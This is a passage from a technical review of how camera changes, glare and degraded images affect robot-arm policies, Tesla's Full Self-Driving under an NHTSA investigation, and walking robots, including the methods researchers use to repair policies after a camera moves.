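The conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* also describes a physical test in which an arm picked up cookies under three levels of each change. With nothing changed, it succeeded in 66.7 per cent of runs. These are the success rates in per cent for the changes that bear on the simulated ranking:

| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
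| Camera | 40 | 40 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Background | 60 | 20 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Noise | 60 | 40 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Starting pose | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40.0 |

Changes to the camera are again among the most harmful, but so are changes to the background, which did the least harm in simulation. The evidence for this reversal is weak. Every score at a single level is a multiple of 20, which suggests five runs at each level and 15 for each average. If so, the 95 per cent interval for an average of 26.7 is about 11 to 52, and one more successful run with a changed background would have given the same average as noise.

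If the difference is real, the choice of task may explain it. The researchers report that the arm did worse when objects looked alike, as different kinds of cookie do. In simulation, the backgrounds rarely resembled the target, so the policy could ignore them. A new surface in a real room can also change the reflections and the camera's automatic exposure, so changing the background may affect the whole image.

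In the same test, the arm relied mostly on the external camera to place a cookie accurately and on the wrist camera to grasp it. A fault in one camera may therefore cause errors at a particular stage of the task. Researchers could test this by covering each camera in turn.

Severe changes of camera, background or noise reduced the model's success to zero, so it is hard to agree with *LIBERO-Plus* that these results confirm the model's robustness. The results do support the paper's observation that success falls steadily as noise increases, although the exact shape of the decline is uncertain because there were so few runs.

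When Tsagkas and colleagues placed three to five extra objects around a small physical arm's target, w²VLA's average score on familiar tasks fell by 16.6 per cent. The arm always performed the right skill, and its heat maps still marked the target sharply. But the gripper sometimes closed in mid-air, so the share of runs in which it touched the right object fell from 100 to 66.7 per cent. Here, too, the arm could locate the target in the image and still miss it in space. In the LIBERO-Plus simulations, extra objects had done little harm to five of the models. Together, the two physical tests suggest that simulations underestimate the damage from harmless-looking changes around the target, but it would take many more runs to be confident of that.

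### Glare, fog and dust on the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) drives the car while a person supervises and must take over when necessary. It uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the investigation covered 2.4 million vehicles.

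By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, involving one death and one recorded injury, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of its investigation. The fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*). Investigators were also examining whether six more crashes were related (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*).

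NHTSA suspects a defect in FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't provide a good enough view and warn the driver. The NAO robot's check for dark or blurred images had much the same purpose. In the suspected sequence, glare or dust hides part of the road, FSD loses the vehicle ahead or never detects it, the warning comes too late or not at all, and the driver, unaware of the problem, doesn't take over in time.

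In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six.

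The drivers' role is less certain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says only that they may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The new alert may be easier to miss, but the agency hasn't concluded that the change contributed to any crash.

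It is also unknown whether radar would have prevented the crashes. In mid-2021, Tesla began to remove radar and introduced the degradation detector. In fog, radar can measure the distance to a vehicle that a camera can't see. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that radar can prevent crashes, but it doesn't show that radar would have prevented these nine.

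The nine crashes also don't show how much glare or fog raises the risk. Estimating that requires knowing how far FSD drives in poor visibility and how often it crashes there compared with clear conditions. NHTSA suspects its count is incomplete, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes. The agency has asked for monthly mileage and for the greatest distance at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would help predict how much the risk rises. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second that detects a stopped vehicle only 60 metres away has two seconds to respond, however good its other decisions are.

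The crashes are consistent with the arm tests, where a change of light often did little harm. Most of LIBERO-Plus's changes of light altered colours and shadows but left the objects visible, whereas glare and fog can hide an object completely, which makes them more like the black frames. Fog also affects all of a car's cameras at once, while the arms in the milder blackout test still had a clear view from the wrist. The investigation doesn't show how glare ranks against other faults, such as a misaligned camera, because NHTSA selected the crashes for their poor visibility.

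In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed phase covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency is examining whether FSD detects poor visibility early enough for the driver to respond, and whether Tesla's updates help. Tesla said in April 2025 that one of these, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the detector update or in which vehicles. In July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 further requests and gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of them in full (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

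## Why does moving a camera do so much damage, and can it be repaired?

Moving an external camera breaks the relation a policy has learned between places in the image and arm movements. Researchers have found several repairs that recover much of the lost success in simulation, but each needs something a working robot may not have, such as a measured camera pose or a new demonstration.

### What a five-degree turn does

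Suppose a camera stands one metre from a cup and a knock turns it by five degrees. The cup now appears in a different place in the image. If the policy converts that place into a position on the table as though the camera hadn't turned, the position is wrong by

$$100\ \text{cm}\times\tan 5^\circ \approx 8.7\ \text{cm}$$

A gripper that opens eight centimetres has one centimetre of clearance on each side of a six-centimetre cup. Turning the camera by even one degree shifts the estimate of the cup's position by 1.7 centimetres, which would make the gripper miss.

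This calculation assumes absolute localisation, in which the policy works out where the cup is relative to the robot's base and uses the joint sensors to send the hand there. In relative localisation, the policy instead closes the gap between hand and cup as both appear in the image. A turned camera shifts them together, so most of the error cancels. If $R$ is the camera's orientation and $\tau$ its location, a point that the camera sees at $p$ lies at $Rp+\tau$ relative to the robot. The gap is then

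$$(Rp_{\text{cup}}+\tau)-(Rp_{\text{hand}}+\tau)=R\,(p_{\text{cup}}-p_{\text{hand}})$$

The camera's location no longer matters, and a five-degree error in $R$ only turns the gap between hand and cup by five degrees. If the hand starts 20 centimetres from the cup, its first movement ends 1.7 centimetres from it. The policy then takes a new image and has only that distance left to cover, so the next error is about 1.5 millimetres. The people who walked to a doorway while looking through a prism reached it in much the same way, by a bent path.

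The cancellation depends on new images, so the 1.7-centimetre error remains if the gripper closes at the end of a long action chunk without a new image. A single camera also shows depth poorly, so the hand can cover the cup in the image while it is still well in front of the cup.

### Which of the two have policies learned?

Trained policies seem to use a mixture. The best evidence comes from a world action model, a policy that predicts the next camera image along with the robot's action. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained one with a single external camera in its usual place, where it succeeded in 93.2 per cent of runs. On the moved-camera tests of LIBERO-Plus, its success rate fell to 61.3 per cent when the camera turned on the spot, 21.4 per cent when it swung around the scene and 7.5 per cent when it moved further away.

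In 226 of the 294 tasks with a turned camera, the turn was eight or ten degrees. If the policy located the target only by its position in the image, a turn of that size would misplace a target one metre away by 14 to 18 centimetres, and nearly every grasp should fail. Fewer grasps failed than that, so the policy must have made some use of the object's position relative to the hand. Swinging the camera around the scene by up to 75 degrees is hard for either method, because the gap between hand and object in the image then points in a very different direction from the real one.

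The result for distance fits relative localisation badly. From further away the gap looks shorter, so the hand should take steps that are too small but still arrive. The predicted images offer a clue. As the camera moved away, they got worse along with the actions. As it swung around the scene, they stayed about as realistic while success fell from 53 to 3 per cent. Distance thus seems to impair the model's picture of the scene, whereas a swing mainly damages the step from picture to action. (The measure of image quality compares the general look of the frames and can't show whether the predicted future was the right one.)

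Observed failures also suggest that the controller misplaces its target. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (Jeong, Chun and Kim, 2026) reports that mislocalising objects was the main failure from new viewpoints in simulation, with occasional failed grasps. On a physical arm, it was the only failure observed. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hand got close to the target but then failed to grasp or place the object precisely. Neither classification gives the direction or size of the miss, so it's hard to tell whether the controller aimed for the wrong absolute position or stopped a relative correction too early. The breakdown in *EgoAVFlow* (2026) is less helpful because it shows which methods produced most of the failed grasps, not how often each cause occurred.

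The robot in *Manipulate-to-Navigate* (2025) is designed to locate targets by their absolute position. It picks a point in the image, and its software uses the camera's measured pose to project that point into the room. Small errors in the measured pose therefore shift the hand's target position.

Measuring depth doesn't solve the problem. In one lifting task, adding a depth image improved Jeong and colleagues' ordinary policy only from 77.0 to 80.7 per cent on unseen views. The small gain makes sense because a depth image gives distances from the camera but doesn't show where the camera is.

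### The table as a clue to the camera's position

A policy trained with many cameras can still fail to learn geometry if the background is fixed. When the robot always stands at the same spot on the same table, each camera pose shows a particular arrangement of table edges and floor. The network can learn which correction goes with each arrangement without ever relating the camera to the arm, and those corrections fail when someone moves the robot along the table.

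Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, built two versions of six simulated tasks to study this shortcut. Both versions varied the cameras over a 180-degree range. In the fixed version, the robot, table and floor kept their relative positions. In the randomised version, the robot's place on the table and the table's place on the floor changed from run to run, so the background no longer indicated where the camera stood relative to the robot. ACT, a policy that outputs sequences of actions, did worse in the randomised version of all six tasks.

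The shortcut is a plausible explanation, but the randomised scenes are also more varied and may be harder to learn for that reason. Training a policy in a fixed scene and then shifting the table would be a more direct test. Giving the policy the true camera pose helped most in the randomised scenes, where the background couldn't reveal it, and this also supports the shortcut explanation. The policy could also infer the pose from the arm, but very little of the arm is visible from some viewpoints.

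### Telling the policy where the camera is

Jiang and colleagues supply the pose pixel by pixel. Every pixel corresponds to a ray that leaves the camera and runs into the scene. With $d$ for the ray's direction and $c$ for the camera's position, both relative to the robot, the network receives six numbers for each pixel:

$$r=(d,\;c\times d)$$

Parallel rays from two different cameras have the same direction $d$, but the cross product $c\times d$ distinguishes them. Replacing $c$ with any other point on the ray gives the same cross product, so the six numbers in $d$ and $c\times d$ describe the line itself. When the camera turns, the cup moves to another pixel, but that pixel comes with the correct line towards the cup.

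This raised success in all 18 combinations of three policies and six tasks, by 11 percentage points on average. The largest gain was from 19.6 to 54.4 per cent and the smallest from 2.0 to 2.4. No policy exceeded 70 per cent on any task, partly because some test cameras had a poor view of the task. A policy without the rays needed several times as many training cameras to match one that received them. The rays also helped on a physical arm in three tasks, tested with 21 runs per setting and with green cloth hiding the background.

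The researchers saw no benefit when they supplied the camera's pose as a single block of numbers instead of one ray per pixel. Randomly cropping the training images helped, probably because an uncropped ray map identifies each training camera almost uniquely, which gives the network another shortcut. Policies did best when they output small changes in the hand's pose, and noticeably worse when they output absolute positions. Jiang and colleagues explain that absolute positions depend heavily on an accurate conversion from camera to robot coordinates, while small steps need only roughly the right direction.

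The drawback is that someone has to measure the camera's pose again whenever the camera moves, and errors in that measurement carry over into the robot's movements. Training data are also a problem. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) points out that many large robot datasets lack reliable camera measurements.

### One demonstration from the new viewpoint

A cheaper repair leaves the camera pose unknown and adjusts what the policy's vision encoder produces. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, used $\pi_{0.5}$, whose encoder turns each patch of the image into a list $F$ of 2,048 numbers. They changed every list in the same way:

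$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales each of the 2,048 numbers and $\beta$ shifts it, which makes about 4,000 adjustable values. The researchers fitted these values to one new demonstration of each task and left the rest of the model unchanged. Average success from new viewpoints rose from 48.5 to 87.1 per cent.

Small corrections inside the encoder, with 4.7 million adjustable values, reached 90.8 per cent. Standard fine-tuning adjusted about a hundred times as many values, 467 million, but did no better, at 90.3 per cent. The main practical burden is that someone has to demonstrate every task again by guiding the arm through it after the camera has moved. The model then needs a short period of training.

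It's surprising that the smallest version works, because it treats every patch of the image alike and so can't move the cup's features back to the patch where they used to be. The rest of the network must already be able to act correctly once the features have been adjusted, either because its earlier training included many viewpoints or because it can get the information elsewhere, perhaps from the wrist camera, which was still running in these tests.

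### Turning the new image back into the old one

Heo and colleagues leave the policy unchanged. They insert a second network between the camera and the policy. This network takes the images from the new camera positions and generates what the cameras would have seen from the old ones, so the policy receives a familiar view.

The repair raised the average success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 69.9 to 94.5 per cent when the external camera was moved. For the largest moves, of up to 15 centimetres and 60 degrees, the rate rose from 45.0 to 92.5 per cent. The repair also works for the wrist camera, where a shift of only three centimetres can halve the success rate. On a set of long tasks with that camera shifted, success rose from 28.6 to 88.6 per cent.

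The generated view has to be good. The table gives average success on the same long tasks with the external camera moved:

| What the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| The new view, unchanged | 49.0% |
| The new view, warped as if the scene were flat | 31.7% |
| A view rebuilt from perfect depth measurements | 81.1% |
| A generated view, network not adapted to simulation | 33.2% |
| A generated view, network adapted to simulation | 88.6% |

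Two of the four repairs performed worse than no repair. The unadapted network had learned from videos of real rooms and produced blurred or distorted images of the simulator. When the researchers used the same network with a physical arm, the arm succeeded about as often from a new viewpoint as from the training view, over ten runs per task.

This method needs the poses of both the old and the new cameras, extra computing hardware and about 30 milliseconds per image. It can fail when objects hide large parts of the scene, or when a single camera stands far from the old viewpoint, because the network then has to fill in parts of the scene that the camera didn't capture. But it needs no new demonstrations, and it avoids a side effect of fine-tuning. When Heo and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on varied views of one task, it succeeded less often from new viewpoints on the other nine tasks.

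### Training for the same action from every view

If two cameras photograph the same moment, the right movement is the same in both images. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, build this into training. They reset the simulator to a recorded moment and render it from the usual camera and from a moved one. If the network's outputs for the two views are $v_0$ and $v_p$, and the correct output is $u$, training minimises

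$$\tfrac12\left(\|v_0-u\|^2+\|v_p-u\|^2\right)+\lambda\|v_0-v_p\|^2$$

The first part rewards correct actions from each view, and the last penalises disagreement between them.

A version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained only on the usual view succeeded in 16.8 per cent of LIBERO-Plus's moved-camera runs. Training on the paired views without the last term raised this to 79.8 per cent, and adding the term raised it to 87.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from seeing more viewpoints. When the last term compared images from different moments, success fell to 25.8 per cent because the network was learning to give similar actions in situations that called for different ones.

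The term seems to matter more for unfamiliar cameras. On a physical arm with three new camera placements, adding it raised success from 48 to 67 of 90 runs. With the training placements, the controller did equally well with or without it. Many of the remaining failures happened when the arm tried to lift headphones from a stand, where the thin band was hard to see and a slightly wrong angle spoiled the grasp.

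The world action model benefited in a similar way. When it was trained with cameras up to 62 degrees to the side, the term raised its average success at 62 to 75 degrees from 63.8 to 76.0 per cent, but did not help at angles between those used in training. Success rose by 40.8 points on tasks about spatial arrangement but fell by 11.6 points on tasks with varied objects. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement between views helps the model learn where to move the hand but does little for the fine geometry of a grasp. Results also differed between the two studies when the camera was raised further than in training. The term helped the world action model but harmed $\pi_{0.5}$.

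Training a world action model also requires exempting its predicted images from the agreement requirement, because those images should differ between cameras. If they were included, the best compromise would shrink the difference between the two predictions to $1/(1+4\lambda)$ of its true size. At the researchers' setting of $\lambda=2$, that is one ninth, and the predicted scene would become a ghosted average of both views.

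Outside a simulator, the method needs several synchronised cameras to film every demonstration, and most existing datasets lack such footage.

### Why the wrist camera was masked

Huang and colleagues hid the wrist camera's images while both training and testing $\pi_{0.5}$, because the policy could otherwise score well on LIBERO-Plus by relying on the wrist view, which the benchmark leaves undisturbed.

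In the group's other study, a released world action model with both cameras succeeded in 80.5 per cent of moved-camera runs. Its success rate was 66.6 per cent with the external image blacked out and 0.2 per cent with the wrist image blacked out. The 66.6 per cent figure is more informative, because a black image can cause failures by itself. Moving the external camera lowered success by 19 percentage points in a model with a wrist camera and by 67 points in a matched model without one.

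Scores from the two kinds of test therefore can't go in one ranking. Li, Zhang and colleagues report 87.2 per cent for the 4,000-value repair, and Huang and colleagues report the same figure for their method. But the policy with the 4,000-value repair could use an undisturbed close-up of the object, while Huang and colleagues' policy had only the moved camera. The test cameras also differed.

### Moving in the camera's own frame

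CamVLA needs no measured camera pose. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, have the policy make two predictions from one external image. One is the hand's next movement as the camera sees it, for example five centimetres to the left in the picture. The other is the camera's pose relative to the robot. A fixed formula then rotates the movement into the robot's own coordinates:

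$$\Delta p_{\text{robot}}=R\,\Delta p_{\text{camera}}$$

As in the cup example, the camera's location cancels, so only an error in the orientation $R$ can misdirect the hand. The researchers added this to two VLAs, $\pi_0$ and GR00T N1.7, and trained them with five cameras around a physical arm. They then swung three of the cameras around the robot's base. These are the average success rates in per cent over five household tasks:

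| Camera moved by | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ with CamVLA | GR00T | GR00T with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3 | 79.0 | 64.7 | 80.7 |
| 5° | 53.3 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 72.3 |
| 10° | 39.3 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 53.0 |
| 15° | 16.0 | 29.3 | 14.7 | 33.0 |

CamVLA does better than $\pi_0$ in every row, even the first, where the camera hasn't moved, so part of its advantage is general skill rather than tolerance of new viewpoints. At ten degrees, $\pi_0$ keeps 62 per cent of its original success rate and CamVLA keeps 70 per cent, a modest difference. At 15 degrees the figures are 25 and 37 per cent, and neither policy would be of much use.

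Errors in the predicted camera poses explain some of the decline. At 15 degrees, the predicted location was off by 27 centimetres, which does no harm, but the predicted orientation was off by 9.4 degrees, which can. When Li, Jiang and colleagues replaced the prediction in simulation with the true orientation plus a random error of five degrees, success fell only from 64.0 to 58.7 per cent. But they drew a new error each time the policy planned a movement, so successive errors partly cancelled, and a consistent error would be a harder test.

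CamVLA should in principle also work with a moving camera, since each conversion uses the camera's orientation when the image was taken, and later camera motion can't spoil a movement the policy has already planned. The CamVLA paper shows a robot working while a person carries the camera about. Heo and colleagues show the same with three hand-held cameras, including a phone, though they need printed markers on the table to track each camera's pose. Neither paper gives success rates for these trials, which show that control from a moving camera is possible but not how reliable it is. The CamVLA paper also reports no test with a shifted wrist camera.

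The extra computing time is only a millisecond per prediction. Training, however, requires several cameras with known poses.

### Was the skill intact all along?

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude from their quick repair that the policy had kept its ability to act and only its visual features were misaligned. There is some support for this. Four thousand numbers seem far too few to teach 40 tasks, and the re-rendering results were achieved without changing the policy at all. For moderate camera moves, the new image evidently contains enough information for the old policy to use once another network has put it into a familiar form.

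The wrist camera makes the one-demonstration result weaker evidence of repair than it appears. According to Huang and colleagues, a public version of $\pi_{0.5}$ performed just as well with its external camera blacked out. Adjusting the 4,000 values might therefore have taught the policy to ignore the misleading external view, without repairing its use of that view. This is easy to test by masking each camera in turn. If the adapted policy does equally well without the external camera, or loses its improvement without the wrist camera, then the adjustment didn't repair its use of the external view.

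The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* proves that if a simple correction brings the new features close to the average feature from training, the policy will act nearly as it would on that average. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a correction that replaced every image's features with that average would meet the condition perfectly but give the policy no information about the scene. The supplement also describes successful runs on five physical tasks but gives no success rates.

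CamVLA gives some evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that the policy lacks only the camera's pose. Given the true pose in simulation, it succeeded in 52.3 per cent of runs when the training cameras were 15 degrees apart, but in only 26.3 per cent when they were 45 degrees apart, so knowing the pose didn't make up for unfamiliar views. The trouble could still lie in the visual features, as Li, Zhang and colleagues believe, or the network may have learned parts of the skill separately for each view. The failed grasps that remain after training for agreement between views are also hard to explain by a misplaced target alone.

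The most informative test would be to adjust the visual features with a demonstration of one task and then try the other tasks from the same new viewpoint. If moving the camera disrupts a single visual mapping and leaves the skills intact, the repair should work for every task. Heo and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned a policy on one task, but they changed far more than its visual features, which may have damaged the other skills. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a demonstration of every task, so their results don't show whether a demonstration of one task would have been enough.

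## When do degraded images make walking robots drift or fall?

A degraded image makes a walking robot drift when the robot uses its camera to choose a route, and can make it fall when it uses the camera to place its feet. On flat ground, many robots stay upright even with a useless image because they balance using proprioception.

Even clear images often arrive too rarely to keep a walking robot balanced. The simulated HumiAct humanoid walks for a second and a half relying on a single image, and in that time an uncorrected lean could grow about a hundredfold. Its separate whole-body controller prevents this with the help of inertial sensors, which detect tilt equally well in the dark.

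### Walking straight without a picture

Inertial sensors are much worse at detecting sideways drift. A robot can face exactly the right way and still slip a few centimetres to the left with every step. *Beyond Decoupled Control* measures how much a camera helps with this, on 15 simulated routes without obstacles. The robot starts 2.2 to 4.3 metres from the goal, facing it, and has ten seconds to get within half a metre. The researchers changed only the image that the policy received, and kept the instruction, the proprioception and the inputs to the whole-body controller the same.

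A fixed walking cycle, replayed without vision for comparison, reached 12 of the 15 goals, and its largest sideways distance from the straight line averaged 0.39 metres. It was too slow to finish the three longest routes. Correcting its heading didn't reduce the drift, but steering by the robot's true position reduced it to 0.23 metres. With clean images, HumiAct reached 14 goals and drifted 0.21 metres, so the camera was about as useful for limiting drift as the robot's exact position.

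When the researchers replaced every image with uniform grey, HumiAct reached only seven goals, fewer than the replayed walk did, and its drift rose to 0.46 metres. The table compares HumiAct's success rates, in per cent, with those of GR00T, the VLA it is built on. The researchers trained both models on the same humanoid demonstrations, and trained a second copy of GR00T with HumiAct's exact recipe for this stage.

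| Image given to the policy | GR00T | GR00T, second copy | HumiAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Five milder corruptions, average | 77.3 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Heavy noise | 60.0 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Heavy blur | 46.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Central quarter covered | 80.0 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Uniform grey | 73.3 | 66.7 | 46.7 |

The milder corruptions (moderate blur, moderate noise, motion blur, strong image compression and an 80 per cent increase in brightness) did little harm to any of the three policies. HumiAct had the highest average but lost nine points, compared with three for GR00T.

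Under heavy blur, GR00T stalled on six routes, advancing less than half a metre on each. With a grey image in place of the picture, it stalled on only one. GR00T therefore reached fewer goals with heavy blur (seven) than with the grey image (11), whereas HumiAct reached 11 with blur and seven with grey. The second copy of GR00T never stalled under heavy blur, so the training recipe seems to be enough to prevent stalling.

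### The vision dependence dilemma

*Beyond Decoupled Control* describes a "vision dependence dilemma". A policy needs its camera to correct its drift, but if it has learned in only a few rooms, it may rely on features of those rooms that are irrelevant to walking, and do badly when those features change.

The researchers added a training stage to try to reduce the second problem. A separate network first learned, from about 178,000 recordings of three robots, to predict how the camera's view changes when a robot walks, turns or handles something. HumiAct then learned to reproduce that network's internal features, which should make it represent motion instead of the look of a particular room. When the researchers shuffled the actions in this stage, average success under the five milder corruptions fell from 84.0 to 74.6 per cent, which is lower than GR00T's. When they left the actions out,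 success was 80.0 per cent, only three fewer successful runs out of 75 than with the original training.

The paper explains HumiAct's large loss with a grey image as a result of using vision well. According to the paper, GR00T falls back on walking without vision, which is good enough on a straight route, whereas HumiAct keeps steering by an image that no longer shows anything. Part of this explanation must be right, because HumiAct did worse than the replayed walk. If the grey image had only removed its visual corrections, HumiAct should have done about as well as the replay.

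But the drift figures don't fit the explanation closely. With a grey image, GR00T drifted 0.50 metres, slightly more than HumiAct, and still reached 11 goals. The second copy of GR00T reached three fewer goals with a grey image than with a clean one, though its drift hardly changed (0.36 and 0.37 metres). Some of these robots may have walked more slowly and run out of time, as the replayed walk did on the longest routes. A grey image could also disturb a policy simply because it is unfamiliar, like the black frames in the arm tests.

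The direction of the drift would help to separate these explanations, but the published figures give only its size. If HumiAct merely loses its corrections, it should stray to the same side as the replayed walk on each route. If the grey image itself pulls it off course, it could stray to the other side. By simple geometry, a robot that walks in a straight line misses the half-metre circle around a goal 4.3 metres away if its heading is off by more than 6.7 degrees. For a goal 2.2 metres away, the limit is 13 degrees.

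Each of the 15 routes counts for 6.7 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. HumiAct reached 14 goals with clean images, but only 12 with each of two other random seeds. Its drop to seven is still large. These are all navigation failures, and the results don't link degraded images to falls. In a separate test with clean images, HumiAct and GR00T each fell on one route. The researchers didn't repeat the image tests on their physical robot, on which they tried each basic movement only three times.

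### How a robot learned to discount its map

Degraded images are more likely to make a robot fall when the controller that moves its legs uses vision to place the feet. Many such robots rely on an elevation map, a grid of ground heights around the robot, built from depth measurements. These measurements can be badly wrong. A shiny metal floor can appear as a trench, a low branch as a wall, and deep snow as solid ground. For this reason, the most reliable legged robots once walked outdoors by touch, without vision.

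Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to rely on a map of terrain heights only when the map was accurate. They first trained a teacher policy in simulation with exact data about the ground. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true ground from a corrupted map. The map had ordinary errors in 60 per cent of training runs, large errors in the heights around each foot in 30 per cent, and was mostly noise in the remaining 10 per cent.

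The student contains a gate that controls how much of the map gets through. If $m$ stands for the features it extracts from the map and $b'$ for a running summary of what the robot has recently sensed, the network computes

$$\alpha=\sigma(g(b')),\qquad b=h(b')+\alpha\odot m$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are small networks, and $\sigma$ keeps each value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result, $b$, is the robot's estimate of its situation, which it uses to compute its next movement. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the map's features contribute almost nothing to the second term, but they can still have some influence through $b'$, which depends on earlier and current map readings as well as on proprioception. The effect resembles human sensory reweighting, although nobody wrote a rule for it or gave the network the noise level of each sense.

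In tests on the physical robot, ANYmal stepped onto a block of soft foam that looked solid in the map, sank, and lowered its estimate of the ground. It kept the corrected estimate after lifting its foot. It also walked into a block of clear plastic that didn't appear in the map, then raised its estimate. The researchers then covered the sensors completely and sent the robot up and down two steps. It bumped into the first step before climbing. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

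In all these cases the robot touched the ground, detected that the map was wrong, and had time to adjust. Vision mainly made the robot faster and more capable. With the map, it walked twice as fast as an earlier policy without vision and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the earlier policy began to get stuck at 20 centimetres. It also finished a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling.

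Miki and colleagues expected the policy to have trouble at narrow cliffs and stepping stones, where nearer ground hides what lies behind it and leaves part of the map missing. The policy fills in the missing part as continuous ground and may step off the edge. A foot can correct for a small height error, but if there is no ground, the robot detects this only when it is already falling.

### Stairs can be felt, gaps can't

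Later work applied the same idea to two-legged robots, which have fewer feet to help them recover from a bad step. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) used a similar network to estimate the terrain reliably from noisy sensors. Some newer policies use depth images directly instead of an elevation map.

One of these is the policy in *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which was trained for a humanoid with 23 joints. It combines each depth image with the last five proprioceptive readings. During training, it also had to predict one type of input from the other, and how its combined estimate would change after each action. On the physical robot, it succeeded in 98 of 100 trials, and both failures were on a 70-centimetre gap.

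In 20 of those trials the robot walked backward up and then down stairs with 15-centimetre steps, and it succeeded every time although its camera couldn't see the steps behind it. In the sequence that Lyu and colleagues show, a foot hits the first step and then clears the rest. This is good evidence that the robot can climb stairs it can't see, but weaker evidence about false images, because the camera was working normally and only pointed the wrong way. Stairs are also regular, and the camera may have shown the steps that the robot had just left.

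A simulated test separated stairs from terrain where a robot can't feel its way. The researchers froze the depth image for the whole run. These are the success rates in per cent for the full policy and for a version trained without the prediction tasks:

| Terrain | Full policy | Without prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100 | 88.5 |
| High platform | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| Stairs down | 84.5 | 76.9 |
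| Gap | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stones | 0 | 0 |

The prediction tasks helped on stairs and platforms, but every version failed in every run on gaps and stepping stones. Miki and colleagues had expected this weakness in their quadruped four years earlier. Better training can help a robot recover from an unexpected step, but the robot cannot locate the next stone from proprioception or an old image.

### Hazards that have no height

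An accurate elevation map can also omit hazards. In *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid among household hazards. Crates and boxes stand out in an elevation map, but a fallen bottle, seven centimetres high, is hard to tell from noise. A phone is 1.4 centimetres thick and a puddle has no height, so neither shows up, although both are visible in a colour image.

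The study compared two policies that turn depth images and proprioception directly into targets for all 29 joints. One of them also receives colour images. Both learned in simulation by copying a teacher that had exact maps of the ground and the hazards. This may put the depth-only policy at a disadvantage, because it had to copy steps over objects it couldn't detect. A run ended in failure as soon as the robot touched a hazard with a foot, fell, or left its corridor.

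The team then disturbed the images and the robot at the same time. At standard strength, they did the following to the images:

- added typical errors of two centimetres to the depth measurements, more than the thickness of the phone
- made the colour image up to 35 per cent darker or brighter, and varied the strength and colour of the lighting
- turned the camera by up to four degrees and shifted it by up to five millimetres
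- held some frames and delayed the images by 60 to 100 milliseconds.

They also made the floor more slippery, changed the robot's weight by up to two kilograms, added noise to its proprioception and pushed it every three to seven seconds. The table shows results on uneven ground, as percentages of runs, with no disturbance and with disturbances at one and a half times the standard strength. The teacher kept its exact maps throughout, so the image disturbances didn't affect it.

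| Policy | Disturbance | Success | Touched a hazard | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, exact maps | None | 93.6 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Teacher, exact maps | 1.5 × standard | 72.8 | 19.7 | 5.8 |
| Depth only | None | 9.4 | 90.3 | 0.3 |
| Depth only | 1.5 × standard | 6.7 | 90.0 | 3.1 |
| Depth and colour | None | 50.6 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| Depth and colour | 1.5 × standard | 28.1 | 58.6 | 11.9 |

Colour images helped most with the hazards that were least visible on the map. They closed at least 74 per cent of the gap in contact rate between the depth-only policy and the teacher for phones and puddles, but no more than 24 per cent for crates and boxes. Even without disturbance, the policy with colour images touched a crate or box in a quarter of its runs, so missing information was only part of the problem.

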